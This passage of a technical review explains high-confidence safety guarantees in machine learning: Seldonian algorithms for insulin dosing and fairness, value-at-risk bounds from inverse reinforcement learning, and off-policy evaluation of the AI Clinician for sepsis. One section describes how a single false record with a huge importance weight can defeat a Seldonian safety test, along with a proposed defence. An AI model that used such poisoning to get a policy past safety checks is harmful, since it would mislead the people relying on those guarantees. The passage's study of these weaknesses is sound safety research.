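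The Seldonian classifiers were less accurate in some cases as a result, and with small samples the algorithms often returned no classifier. The limits were also fairly loose. Under demographic parity, for example, the shares of men and women predicted to succeed could differ by up to 15 percentage points.

### Simulated insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes don't produce enough insulin, and many inject a dose before each meal. A program called a bolus calculator works out the dose. The version in this study used the formula

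$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood sugar} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrates in the meal}}{CR}$$

CF and CR are set for each patient. If CR is too low, the patient gets too much insulin and blood sugar can fall dangerously low, which may cause confusion, coma or death. If CR is too high, blood sugar stays too high, which usually does damage more slowly.

Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. On each simulated day, the patient's settings were drawn at random from a range a doctor might have proposed. The algorithm considered 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original. Its objective penalised both high and low blood sugar. Its constraint, with δ = 0.05, was that a change must not make low blood sugar more common. With so few candidates, the algorithm did not need to split the data.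 It tested them all on the same records and divided δ among the tests to account for their number.

The design also avoided the enormous importance weights of the advertising problem, because one random draw fixed the settings for a whole day and there were no weights to multiply together. The estimate for a candidate was the average over the days whose settings fell in its range, apart from a correction based on an approximate model of the patient. About 45 of 180 days would count towards any one candidate, compared with one user in a million in the coin-flip example from advertising.

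Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm needed between one and five months of data to change the settings, and it never made low blood sugar more prevalent. A similar algorithm without the constraint always changed the settings, and with little data it often made low blood sugar worse. By about 75 days, the unconstrained algorithm's changes were safe at least 95% of the time. The Seldonian algorithm began returning solutions frequently at about the same point, so the guarantee caused little delay. An early version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), put that point at 100 to 150 days. The guarantee is still useful because a doctor using the unconstrained algorithm would have no way to tell that 75 days of data were enough.

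The guarantee is weak, though, because it covers only having no more low blood sugar than under the random mix of settings, some of which caused frequent lows. A real patient would have to use that mix for months to produce the data. A patient who kept to one good setting would produce no data about alternatives.

The paper presents both studies "only as proof of principle" and says that nobody should use the resulting models as they are. A clinical version would need a more sophisticated calculator, such as one that accounts for insulin still active from earlier doses.

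### Harms that nobody specified

The simulated patient spent more time with high blood sugar under the new insulin settings, because no constraint prevented it. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in every trial. This was correct, because each of the 27 candidates would have either increased high blood sugar or made the main objective worse.

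Researchers who notice a side effect in a simulation can run the experiment again, but a real patient would already have suffered it. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not deal with harms the user never considered. A 2020 NeurIPS meta-review of later work on these algorithms similarly noted that diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight, whatever the mathematical guarantee.

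Users can also make conflicting demands. For the simulated job applicants, no model can give both groups similar average predictions and similar average errors. A Seldonian algorithm will nearly always return no solution when asked for both, which is more useful than silently dropping one, but someone still has to decide which demand to give up.

### When a refusal is not an option

"No solution found" is a harmless result when an older system can stay in use. The first version of a product has no older system to fall back on, and Thomas and colleagues concede that their approach may not be viable where some decision has to be made. A team with a launch date might also respond to this result by trying another model on the same test data, and each further attempt can raise the risk of error further above δ.

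For cases with too little data, the researchers mention a weaker standard, under which the algorithm may return a model unless someone could use the data to show with high confidence that it is harmful. This reverses the burden of proof. With 20 records, hardly any model would fail the test, so the standard is weakest when a team has the least data.

Setting data aside can also make a model less accurate. In the grade study, a fifth of the data was still about 8,700 students, which is plenty for a formula with nine exam scores. A larger model with fewer records would lose more accuracy. A team can't retrain on all the data after the model passes, because the safety test applies only to the model tested. Testing a short list of candidates, as in the insulin study, avoids splitting the data, but somebody must already have good candidates.

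Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, blend a trusted old policy with a new one instead of accepting or refusing the new one outright. They use data from the old policy to decide how far the blend can move towards the new one. The method needs no access to the new policy's training, so a company could apply it to a model from another supplier.

Its guarantee is weaker, however, because it limits only the expected harm, averaged over all the data sets the user might have drawn. An average harm rate of 5% could mean that one data set in ten leads to a policy that does harm half the time, while the others lead to harmless policies. A Seldonian constraint with a 5% limit on the harm rate and δ = 0.05 would rule that out. The method also starts from a policy already known to be safe, so it doesn't help with a first release either.

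### Corrupted data and new populations

The safety test assumes that the records are correct. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas found that someone could badly break the guarantees of several algorithms by adding a single false record.

The most damaging record combines the largest possible importance weight with the best possible return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, a log has 1,000 genuine records whose weights total about 1,000, and someone adds one record with a weight of 100,000 and a return of 1. If the algorithm divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights, as many do to get tighter estimates, the estimate will be at least 0.99. Hoeffding's margin for this many records is about 0.04, so the lower bound will be about 0.95 however bad the new policy is.

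An attacker is the worst case, but a device fault or a misread doctor's note could produce a similar record by accident. Ozisik and Thomas propose an algorithm that limits the weights. To set the limit, the user has to know the largest number of corrupt records the data could contain, which a hospital is unlikely to know.

False records matter much less when all records count equally. In the hypothetical grade test, one false record among 4,000 could move a group's average error by at most 0.002 points. Corruption is therefore a serious objection to guarantees based on large importance weights, but not to those based on plain averages.

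A change in population can undermine either kind. Suppose a model is right for 95% of younger people and 85% of older people. In a city where 80% of people are younger, it is right 93% of the time. In a second city where only 30% are younger, it is right 88% of the time, so a lower bound of 92% from the first city would be wrong there.

In 2022, Giguere and colleagues published a Seldonian method for this kind of demographic shift. According to Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, the method uses data from one city to train models that are fair in another city with different demographics. Any such guarantee needs an assumption about how the two cities are related. If only the mix of ages differs and the new mix is known, an analyst can reweight the old records to match it. But reweighting by age won't reveal whether the model is also less accurate in the new city for people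 of the same age.

### The Seldonian Toolkit and its users

If lack of expertise keeps people from using these algorithms, good software should help. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) describes a package with three parts. One trains and tests models, another compares them with standard methods, and the third lets users assemble constraints by dragging blocks. For instance, a user could require that a lender's approval rates for men and women differ by at most 15 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence.

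The package works with common machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch, and comes with tutorials. According to its home page, it can't train random forests or other models that lack a fixed set of parameters, which excludes some popular methods for tabular data.

In their demonstration, Hoag and colleagues predicted simulated house prices in two postcode areas and required similar accuracy in both. The Seldonian algorithm never broke this requirement, while ordinary regression always did. However, the Seldonian algorithm needed about 1,000 records before it returned anything, and it predicted prices less accurately than ordinary regression. The only users the paper mentions are six groups of computer science graduate students at the University of Massachusetts, where most of its authors work.

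*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adapts the Seldonian candidate search and safety test to language models. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), by Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, extends the framework to machines that must work with unfamiliar partners, such as warehouse robots from different makers. Zorzi and colleagues tested their method on three simulated games. In a two-player version of blackjack, it needed about 5,000 recorded games before it began choosing policies. With very small data sets, the t-test version occasionally accepted a bad policy, but the exact version did not. They describe real-world use as a goal for later work.

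A search found no published accounts of deployed systems that use a Seldonian algorithm. Companies may use them without saying so, and the toolkit was new when its developers described its users. Still, loose bounds don't explain the absence very well, at least for problems like the grade study, where the t-test version worked with the data available and better exact bounds now exist. The toolkit also does most of the statistical work, but an organisation still needs a reason to set a limit on harm and to hold back a product when the algorithm returns "no solution found".

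## Value-at-risk bounds when the reward is unknown

The bounds for advertising and insulin dosing started from a score, such as clicks or episodes of low blood sugar. For many jobs people want robots to do, nobody has written down such a score. A nurse can show a robot how to lift a patient out of bed, but would find it hard to say how many seconds of delay are acceptable to spare the patient a little discomfort. The robot can copy the demonstration, but without a score there is no obvious quantity to bound.

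*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) presents a method that infers which reward functions the demonstrator might have had in mind, then bounds how far the robot's policy could fall short of the best policy under the plausible ones.

### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward, the score for each step, that would explain observed behaviour. Behaviour alone never determines the reward. Suppose a person carrying boxes walks round a carpet, which takes 4 seconds longer than crossing it. Avoiding the carpet must be worth more than 4 seconds to them, but it could be worth 5 seconds or 500.

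The Bayesian version of the method keeps all the possibilities and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior, which states how likely each reward is before anyone has seen a demonstration, and updates it to a posterior, which takes the demonstrations into account. The update needs a model of how people act on their preferences. The usual model says that a demonstrator with reward R, in situation s, takes action a with probability

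$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{c\,Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{c\,Q_R(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total future reward from taking action $a$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The number $c$ describes how reliable the demonstrator is. When $c = 0$ the actions are random, and when $c$ is very high the demonstrator almost never makes a mistake.

Brown and Niekum treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as whether the floor is carpeted. They fix the total size of the weights because multiplying every weight by 1,000 would make every shortfall 1,000 times as large without changing the best policy. Their prior treats all remaining combinations of weights as equally likely.

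### The bound from 59 draws

A computer can't usually write the posterior down as a formula, but it can draw rewards from it at random. For each drawn reward R, it calculates the shortfall of the policy π under test:

$$Z = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}$$

$V_R^{*}$ is the expected total reward of the best policy under R, and $V_R^{\pi}$ is that of π. Suppose π has a robot cross the carpet, when going around it would carry a penalty of 4 seconds. If a draw of R sets the penalty for crossing at 10 seconds, the shortfall is 6 seconds. If a draw sets it at 3 seconds, crossing was the right choice and the shortfall is zero.

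The quantity to bound is the value at risk, a measure from finance. The 95% value at risk is the level that the shortfall stays below with 95% posterior probability. An estimate read directly from a small sample could be too low, because the sample may happen to contain few bad cases. Brown and Niekum therefore sort the sampled shortfalls and pick one high enough to allow for this.

With 59 independent draws, the one to pick is the largest. Each draw has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95% quantile, so the chance that all 59 do is

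$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485$$

With 59 independent draws of the shortfall, the chance that all of them fall below the 95% quantile is at most 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. The largest draw is therefore an upper bound on that quantile with 95% confidence. With 58 draws, the chance of failure could be 5.1%, which is slightly too high. With 93 draws, the second largest is also a valid bound. Bounding the 99% quantile with the same confidence takes at least 299 draws. The argument works for any distribution of shortfalls.

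The two percentages in this bound cover different kinds of uncertainty. The 95% quantile concerns what the demonstrator wants, and it depends on the prior and the model of the demonstrator. The 95% confidence concerns only random sampling error, and a longer computer run can raise it as close to 100% as desired.

### Grid worlds and a driving simulator

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grids of 81 cells, with eight kinds of terrain whose rewards the robot had to infer. Each move had a 30% chance of sending the robot sideways. They kept every 20th step of a 10,000-step sampling run, which left 495 draws. For policies from an existing learning algorithm, the table compares their bound on the shortfall with an older one based on a Hoeffding-type inequality, both at 95% confidence.

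| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Grids where it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% value at risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Hoeffding-type | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The fixed weights and discount factor limit the shortfall in these grids to at most 10, so the Hoeffding-type bound is vacuous in every column. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound's result with one.

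The older bound is so loose partly because it has to hold whatever the demonstrator wants. The value-at-risk bound excludes rewards that would make the demonstrator's actions improbable, so it depends on the model being right. The model was nearly right in this experiment because the true rewards came from the same distribution as the prior, and the demonstrators acted optimally, which a c of 100 describes well. When the model is right, the true reward behaves like one more draw from the posterior and should break a bound of this kind about 3.5% of the time, which is close to the observed 2%. The experiment therefore confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about demonstrators who don't fit the model.

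A second comparison used a simulated highway and one 100-step demonstration of safe driving. The baseline was a feature-count bound, which compares how often the demonstrator and the policy encounter each feature and assumes that the whole reward depends on the feature with the largest difference.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | 95% value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
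| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranked the safe driver last, behind the one that aimed at other cars. The demonstrator had used all the lanes, so the safe driver's preference for the right lane changed the counts more than the other driver's collisions did. The value-at-risk bound ranked the drivers correctly because it used the demonstrator's choices as well as the totals, and a demonstrator who keeps changing lanes to avoid cars probably cares about not hitting them. Since the simulator had no true reward, this test shows only that the bound can rank policies.

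### Deciding when a robot has seen enough

A robot can use a bound of this kind to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) express the shortfall as a share of the gap between the best policy and a random one, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. The user picks a limit, say 0.3, and the robot stops when the bound on the 95% value at risk falls below that limit.

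Checking an ordinary confidence bound after every demonstration gives it many chances to pass by luck. A posterior probability doesn't have this problem if the prior and the demonstrator model are right, because it already accounts for every demonstration so far. The samples used to estimate that probability can still be unrepresentative at any one check, but drawing more of them reduces that risk.

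In simulated grid and driving tasks, the robots were nearly always correct when they decided they had seen enough demonstrations. They needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than robots that tested themselves on held-out ones. Trinh and colleagues also recruited 11 people to teach a grid task and a driving task through a web interface. The robots stopped after seeing the right action in 22% of the possible situations in the grid task and 25% in the driving task, and the participants rated the resulting policies 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5. Two simpler stopping rules received lower ratings, but not significantly lower. Ratings are weaker evidence than a measured shortfall, which couldn't be computed because the participants' rewards were unknown.

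The robot can also request a demonstration in whichever situation has the highest value at risk, as in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019). The researchers tested this on a robot learning to put a vase in the middle of a table without placing it on other objects. Over 100 simulated trials, the robot made smaller errors than one that chose its requests at random, and the 95% value at risk stayed above its actual worst error. The researchers also tried the learned preferences on a physical robot. In grid tests, another method learned more from each question but took over 14 minutes to choose one, while the risk-aware method took a hundredth of a second.

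Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out a weakness in this rule. The risk at a starting point may come from a decision several steps later, and asking about that decision would be more useful. They propose a rule for finding such decisions and prove a limit on how many questions it needs on average, the first such guarantee for demonstrators who make mistakes. On 100-cell grids, a version of the rule needed about 50 answers to be 90% sure of a policy within 0.1 of the best. For a grid of that size with four actions and a typical discount on future rewards (10% per step), the proven limit is about 1.5 trillion. The theorem shows that the questions will eventually be enough, but its limit is too high to be useful for planning a training session.

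### Losses beyond the quantile

Value at risk does not measure how bad the worst cases are. Suppose two policies lose nothing under 96 of 100 equally likely rewards. Under each of the other four, the first policy loses 1 point and the second loses 1,000. The 95% value at risk is zero for both. Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, is 0.8 for the first and 800 for the second.

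Conditional value at risk is also easier to optimize than value at risk. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient on all large problems. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) shows that a standard linear program can find the policy with the best conditional value at risk, or the best mix of that and average performance. On a laptop, this took a few hundred seconds for problems with thousands of states.

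In one example, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Replacement is expensive, while leaving an old machine alone probably costs little but could cost a lot. The policy with the best average outcome never replaces parts, while the policy with the best conditional value at risk always replaces them in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous actions and to settings where nobody knows in advance what each action will do.

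This produces a cautious policy rather than a bound, and Brown and colleagues state that their algorithm "does not guarantee safety". The optimisation's risk figure tends to be too optimistic, because the algorithm chose the policy to suit those particular draws. A team could correct this by evaluating the finished policy on fresh draws. Generating them takes only computing time, whereas an advertiser who has used up a test set has to wait for more visitors.

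### A planning problem for every draw

However, the computation can take years. The formula for the demonstrator's behaviour contains $Q_R$, the value of acting as well as possible under R, so the computer must work out the best policy for each reward whose probability it calculates. This is quick on a grid of 81 cells. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reports that it took more than ten hours for an Atari video game on a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps, the number used in the grid experiments, would take over 11 years.

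Their alternative, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, uses rankings of demonstrations, much as developers train chatbots on rankings of answers. It adds up the reward for each recorded game and checks whether higher-ranked games get higher totals, which requires no planning. A neural network first reduces each screen to 64 features, so only 64 weights remain uncertain. With 12 ranked games, a laptop produced 100,000 draws of these weights in about five minutes. Without planning, though, the method can't determine how well the best policy would do under each draw, so it gives a lower bound on the evaluated policy's total reward instead of an upper bound on its shortfall.

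The table shows some of the results. The bounds are in units of the inferred reward, so only their order can be compared with the game scores.

| Game | Policy | Game score | Average inferred reward | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Least trained | 481 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Beam Rider | Most trained | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | Least trained | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
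| Breakout | Most trained | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout | Trained on the inferred reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |

In Beam Rider, a player that does nothing survives until the emulator stops the game after about 100,000 steps. This policy had the highest average return because most plausible rewards gave a little credit for each step. But its lower bound was poor, because under some plausible rewards those steps added up to a large penalty.

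The bounds were less useful on Breakout, where a team that released the policy with the highest lower bound would have chosen one that scores 41 and rejected the best one, which scores 401. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the demonstrations gave no evidence about whether hitting the upper rows of bricks was good. The best policy's bound was still valid, since a lower bound may be far below the true value. The bounds also ranked a policy that does nothing above the least trained one. Adding two more ranked games, one from the best policy and one from the idle policy, moved their bounds to 289.1 and −13.5, respectively.

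Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a different shortcut that still works with unranked demonstrations. Their method draws the Q values directly and calculates the reward from them:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The expectation is over the next situation s′, and γ is the discount on future rewards. Computing Q values from rewards requires solving a planning problem, but computing rewards from Q values takes only a subtraction.

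*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines this shortcut with a neural network that approximates the posterior, and applies the method to two Atari games using raw screen images. On small grids, where the results could be checked, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier fast method.

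The new method was less accurate about the worst cases. When the researchers used it to choose cautious policies, the policies averaged 50 under the worst 10% of plausible rewards, compared with 62 for the slower sampling method, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best gets 100. The researchers suggest that the new method's approximation is poorer in the tails of the posterior, which a value-at-risk bound depends on.

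### What more draws can't fix

The 59-draw calculation assumes independent draws, but the usual sampling method produces a Markov chain, in which each draw is a small change to the one before. Fifty-nine draws in a row may be nearly identical and miss whole regions of plausible rewards. Keeping only every 20th draw, as Brown and Niekum did, reduces the problem but requires a longer run. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) thinned 200 draws to 50 for this reason. It did not compute a value-at-risk bound, but 50 draws would have been too few for one, because even independent draws would give 92% confidence instead of 95%.

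Longer runs solve that problem, but they don't correct errors in the model. Suppose the person in the carpet example goes round nine times out of ten. Under the usual model, this means that c times the advantage of going round equals ln 9, or about 2.2. If c is 1 per second, the person is careful, and a robot that crosses the carpet has a shortfall of 2.2 seconds. If c is 0.1 per second, the person is careless but minds a great deal, and the shortfall is 22 seconds. Watching a thousand more trips would confirm the nine-to-one odds but wouldn't show which value of c is right.

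Brown and Niekum saw this effect in their grids when they gave demonstrators a 20% chance of a random action at each step. With c between 1 and 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the feature-count baseline. With c at 50, they often underestimated the true shortfall because the method treated the demonstrators' mistakes as preferences. Trinh and colleagues found more tolerance for mistakes, with wrong decisions to stop staying below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal. In their user study, 14% of the demonstrations in the grid task and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal, both within that range. They suggest measuring each teacher's reliability before training, which would help in choosing c.

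A 95% bound may not hold if people's mistakes follow a pattern that the model of their behaviour leaves out. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that real human behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The result is mathematical and doesn't show how often real demonstrators cause such errors. But a robot's developer would need to rule them out before relying on the bound, and the sampled rewards don't reveal them.

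Missing features are even harder to notice. If the robot's features don't include fragility, no sampled reward function will penalise breaking a fragile object. A robot that handles a glass vase like a plastic cup could then have a bound close to zero, at any confidence level. In the Atari work, the neural network learns the features itself, and Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if those features are good. They leave detecting missing features to future work.

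### Inverse reinforcement learning in deployed systems

Inverse reinforcement learning is widely used. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues cite its use for routes in Google Maps worldwide and in self-driving vehicles in heavy traffic. They note that such systems generally learn a single best estimate of the reward. Bounding the value at risk requires sorting draws from a distribution over rewards, which a single estimate does not provide.

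Until recently, the computation required was enough to explain why these bounds were rare in deployed systems, since computing a full posterior was infeasible for anything much larger than a grid. The 2020 and 2026 methods have weakened that explanation, and the remaining obstacles have more to do with assumptions. Trinh and colleagues say that putting their method on a physical robot mainly requires integrating software and having a person available to give demonstrations. However, they also assume that the robot and the person pay attention to the same features, and that the robot can translate human movements into its own, which they call strong assumptions.

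The companies that already use inverse reinforcement learning may also have less need for the bound. A navigation service can measure its errors directly by comparing its suggestions with the routes that millions of drivers take. The bound would be more useful for a hospital robot with six demonstrations and no safe way to practise on patients, but there seems to be no published account of a deployed robot whose release depended on such a bound.

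## Bounds from hospital records in sepsis treatment

Intensive care units have detailed records of how doctors treated tens of thousands of patients and who survived. Off-policy evaluation could in principle use these records to test a new treatment policy without putting patients at risk. Researchers have tried this most often with sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

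The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used high-confidence bounds to argue that the system's policy was better than the doctors' decisions.

### What the AI Clinician learned

Komorowski and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps, with 48 variables at each step. A clustering algorithm grouped these data into 750 states, each representing patients in similar condition. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 possible actions. To model how patients respond, the researchers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action. They assigned a return of +100 for survival and −100 for death, then used an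 algorithm to find a policy, which chose the action with the highest expected return in each state. To keep the policy close to known practice, they left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

The training data came from 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital, and the final test used 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units across the United States. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the test data received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

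### Bounds on 500 candidate policies

The researchers built 500 versions of the model, each with its own grouping of patients into states and its own policy. They estimated each policy's value with importance weights, dividing the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights. They used a bootstrap to compute approximate 95% bounds and chose the policy with the highest lower bound. Once they had built more than a few models, the highest lower bound was above the upper bound for the doctors. In a caption, they call the improvement "guaranteed" within the accepted risk.

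Choosing the highest of 500 bounds from the same patients means the 95% confidence level is no longer guaranteed. The final test avoids this problem because its patients were not used to make the choice. In that test, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors, and Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the AI Clinician's treatments were "on average reliably higher" in value.

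The returns are easier to judge when converted to death rates. The method discounts rewards by 1% per step. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) report in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that stays in the training data averaged 14.4 steps. Over a stay of that length, a survivor's return shrinks from 100 to about 87. The doctors' 56.9 then corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the actual in-hospital rate of 16.4%. The AI policy's 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 2%, or 8% without any discounting. The 2018 article notes that 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had all failed, so an improvement this large from changing the doses of two old treatments is a reason to doubt the estimate.

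One of the researchers' own checks also gave a weaker result. They kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy with 500 different groupings of patients, and the AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of them.

### How many patients the estimate rests on

Importance weights can make a large set of records much less informative than it looks. The effective sample size measures this loss. For patients with weights $w_i$, it is

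$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of patients. Suppose instead that one of 1,000 patients has a weight of 100 and the other 999 have weights of 0.1. The weights add up to 199.9, so about half of the estimate depends on whether that one patient lived. The squares of the weights add up to about 10,010, so the effective sample size is 199.9² / 10,010, or about four.

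Long sequences of decisions make weights this uneven, as in the coin-flip example from advertising. If doctors choose a policy's recommended action half the time, only about 4 of 3,855 patients will have received the recommended action at all ten steps, and the rest will have a weight of zero.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports this kind of test on 3,855 sepsis patients from the Boston data. On average, 25 of them had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. The formula would give 25 at most, and less if the weights were unequal. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole cohort, because a short stay leaves fewer chances for the doctors and the policy to disagree. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167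 patients. Three of the AI Clinician's five developers co-wrote both this study and *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which warns that the cohort amounted to "only a few dozen" patients.

Even with larger databases and newer policies, a few patients can still account for most of the weight in an estimate. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a policy for preventing blood clots after a stroke and found an effective sample size of 93.6 among 44,894 patients. The largest weight was close to a quadrillion. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) tested a sepsis policy built on a language model. One patient out of 500 had two thirds of the total weight, even though a cap had limited 47% of the step-by-step ratios.

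| Policy | Patients | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, doctors' most common action | 3,855 | 167 at most |
| Sepsis, learned policy | 3,855 | 25 at most |
| Stroke, learned policy | 44,894 | 93.6 |
| Sepsis, language-model policy | 500 | 1.9 |

Lee et al. point out that their main estimates come from a different method, which fits a model of future outcomes, and that the sample size of 1.9 does not apply to it. This method can use every patient, but its estimate depends on the model's extrapolation where doctors seldom did what the policy recommends.

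With only 25 patients, an exact bound on the death rate would be loose. Suppose all 25 count equally and two die, a death rate of 8%. The exact 95% upper bound is then 23%, above the 21% death rate under the doctors' care in that cohort, so this bound would give a hospital no evidence that the policy was better.

A bootstrap can hide the problem. If four patients carry nearly all the weight and a fifth of patients die, there is a 41% chance that all four survived. As with a perfect test score, the bootstrap estimates would then vary little, giving a narrow interval close to zero deaths. In their 2019 paper, Komorowski and colleagues defend the bootstrap as accurate with less data than exact methods require and "safe enough" for healthcare. They cite the papers by Thomas and colleagues and *Bootstrapping with Models*, but the experiments in those papers used simulated problems in which the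 old policy's probabilities were known or easy to estimate, and the results can't be applied to a handful of patients.

The AI Clinician's evaluation avoided zero weights by softening the policy, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time. This increases the effective sample size only slightly. If the 1% is divided equally among the other 24 actions, each decision where the doctor departed from the recommendation makes the patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than following it would, for actions that doctors chose equally often. Neither the 2018 article nor its methods section reports an effective sample size, so readers can't tell how many of the 79,073 admissions had much influence on the estimate.

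In the developers' 2019 paper, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, which offers some reassurance that the policy recommends familiar treatments. This helps in judging a single decision, but evaluating a sequence requires much more agreement between the policy and the treatments patients received. If 5% of patients matched at each step, one in 8,000 would match for three steps, or about ten in the whole test set.

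### The policy that never treats anyone

In the 2018 article's results, a policy of giving no fluids and no vasopressors usually scored higher than the doctors. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued that this "does not pass the smell test". Doctors treat the sickest patients intensively, and many of those patients die anyway. Their deaths count against the doctors but barely count in the score of any policy that would have treated them differently.

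The developers replied that the no-treatment result is an artefact, because the estimate uses only patients who received neither drug, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI policy's estimate can't have been inflated in the same way, because the policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. If healthy untreated patients had dominated the results, it would have recommended no treatment.

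The first half of the reply concedes that the estimator can rank a dangerous policy above standard care. In theory, the weights correct for severity by giving large weights to very ill patients who went untreated, but they can't do this if the records contain no such patients. The second half is weaker than it looks, because the policy's recommendations came from the model of how patients move between states, and the weights were used afterwards to score and select policies. A policy can recommend plenty of drugs and still get its score from the few patients who did well on the recommended doses.

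Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern in a different group of sepsis patients. The learned policy seemed better than the doctors under one estimator, but under another that did not use a patient model, this advantage disappeared and never treating anyone seemed best.

Their study also casts doubt on the other main evidence for the AI Clinician, that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. They plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses for three policies: a learned one, a random one, and one that never treats. All three curves were similar, with the lowest mortality near zero difference. Sicker patients get larger doses, so patients whose doses are far from almost any recommendation tend to be sicker.

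Jeter and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the AI Clinician was less convincing. They used their own model, with hourly steps, and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the policy recommended no treatment. The developers objected that this was a different model on a small part of the data, that it left out the decision of when to start treatment, and that a single patient proves little. These objections are fair, but they don't affect the criticism of the weights.

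### Doctors' probabilities have to be estimated

Doctors' notes don't contain the probabilities that importance weights require, so researchers estimate them from what doctors did for similar patients.

Small errors in these estimates multiply across steps. If doctors chose an action 30% of the time and a model estimates 25%, the weight for that step is 1.2 times its correct value. The same error at each of 13 steps makes the patient's weight about 11 times its correct value.

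In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that an average error of 0.06 in the action probabilities could change a policy's estimated value by more than 50%. They measured this in a simple navigation problem with 15 steps, where the true probabilities were known.

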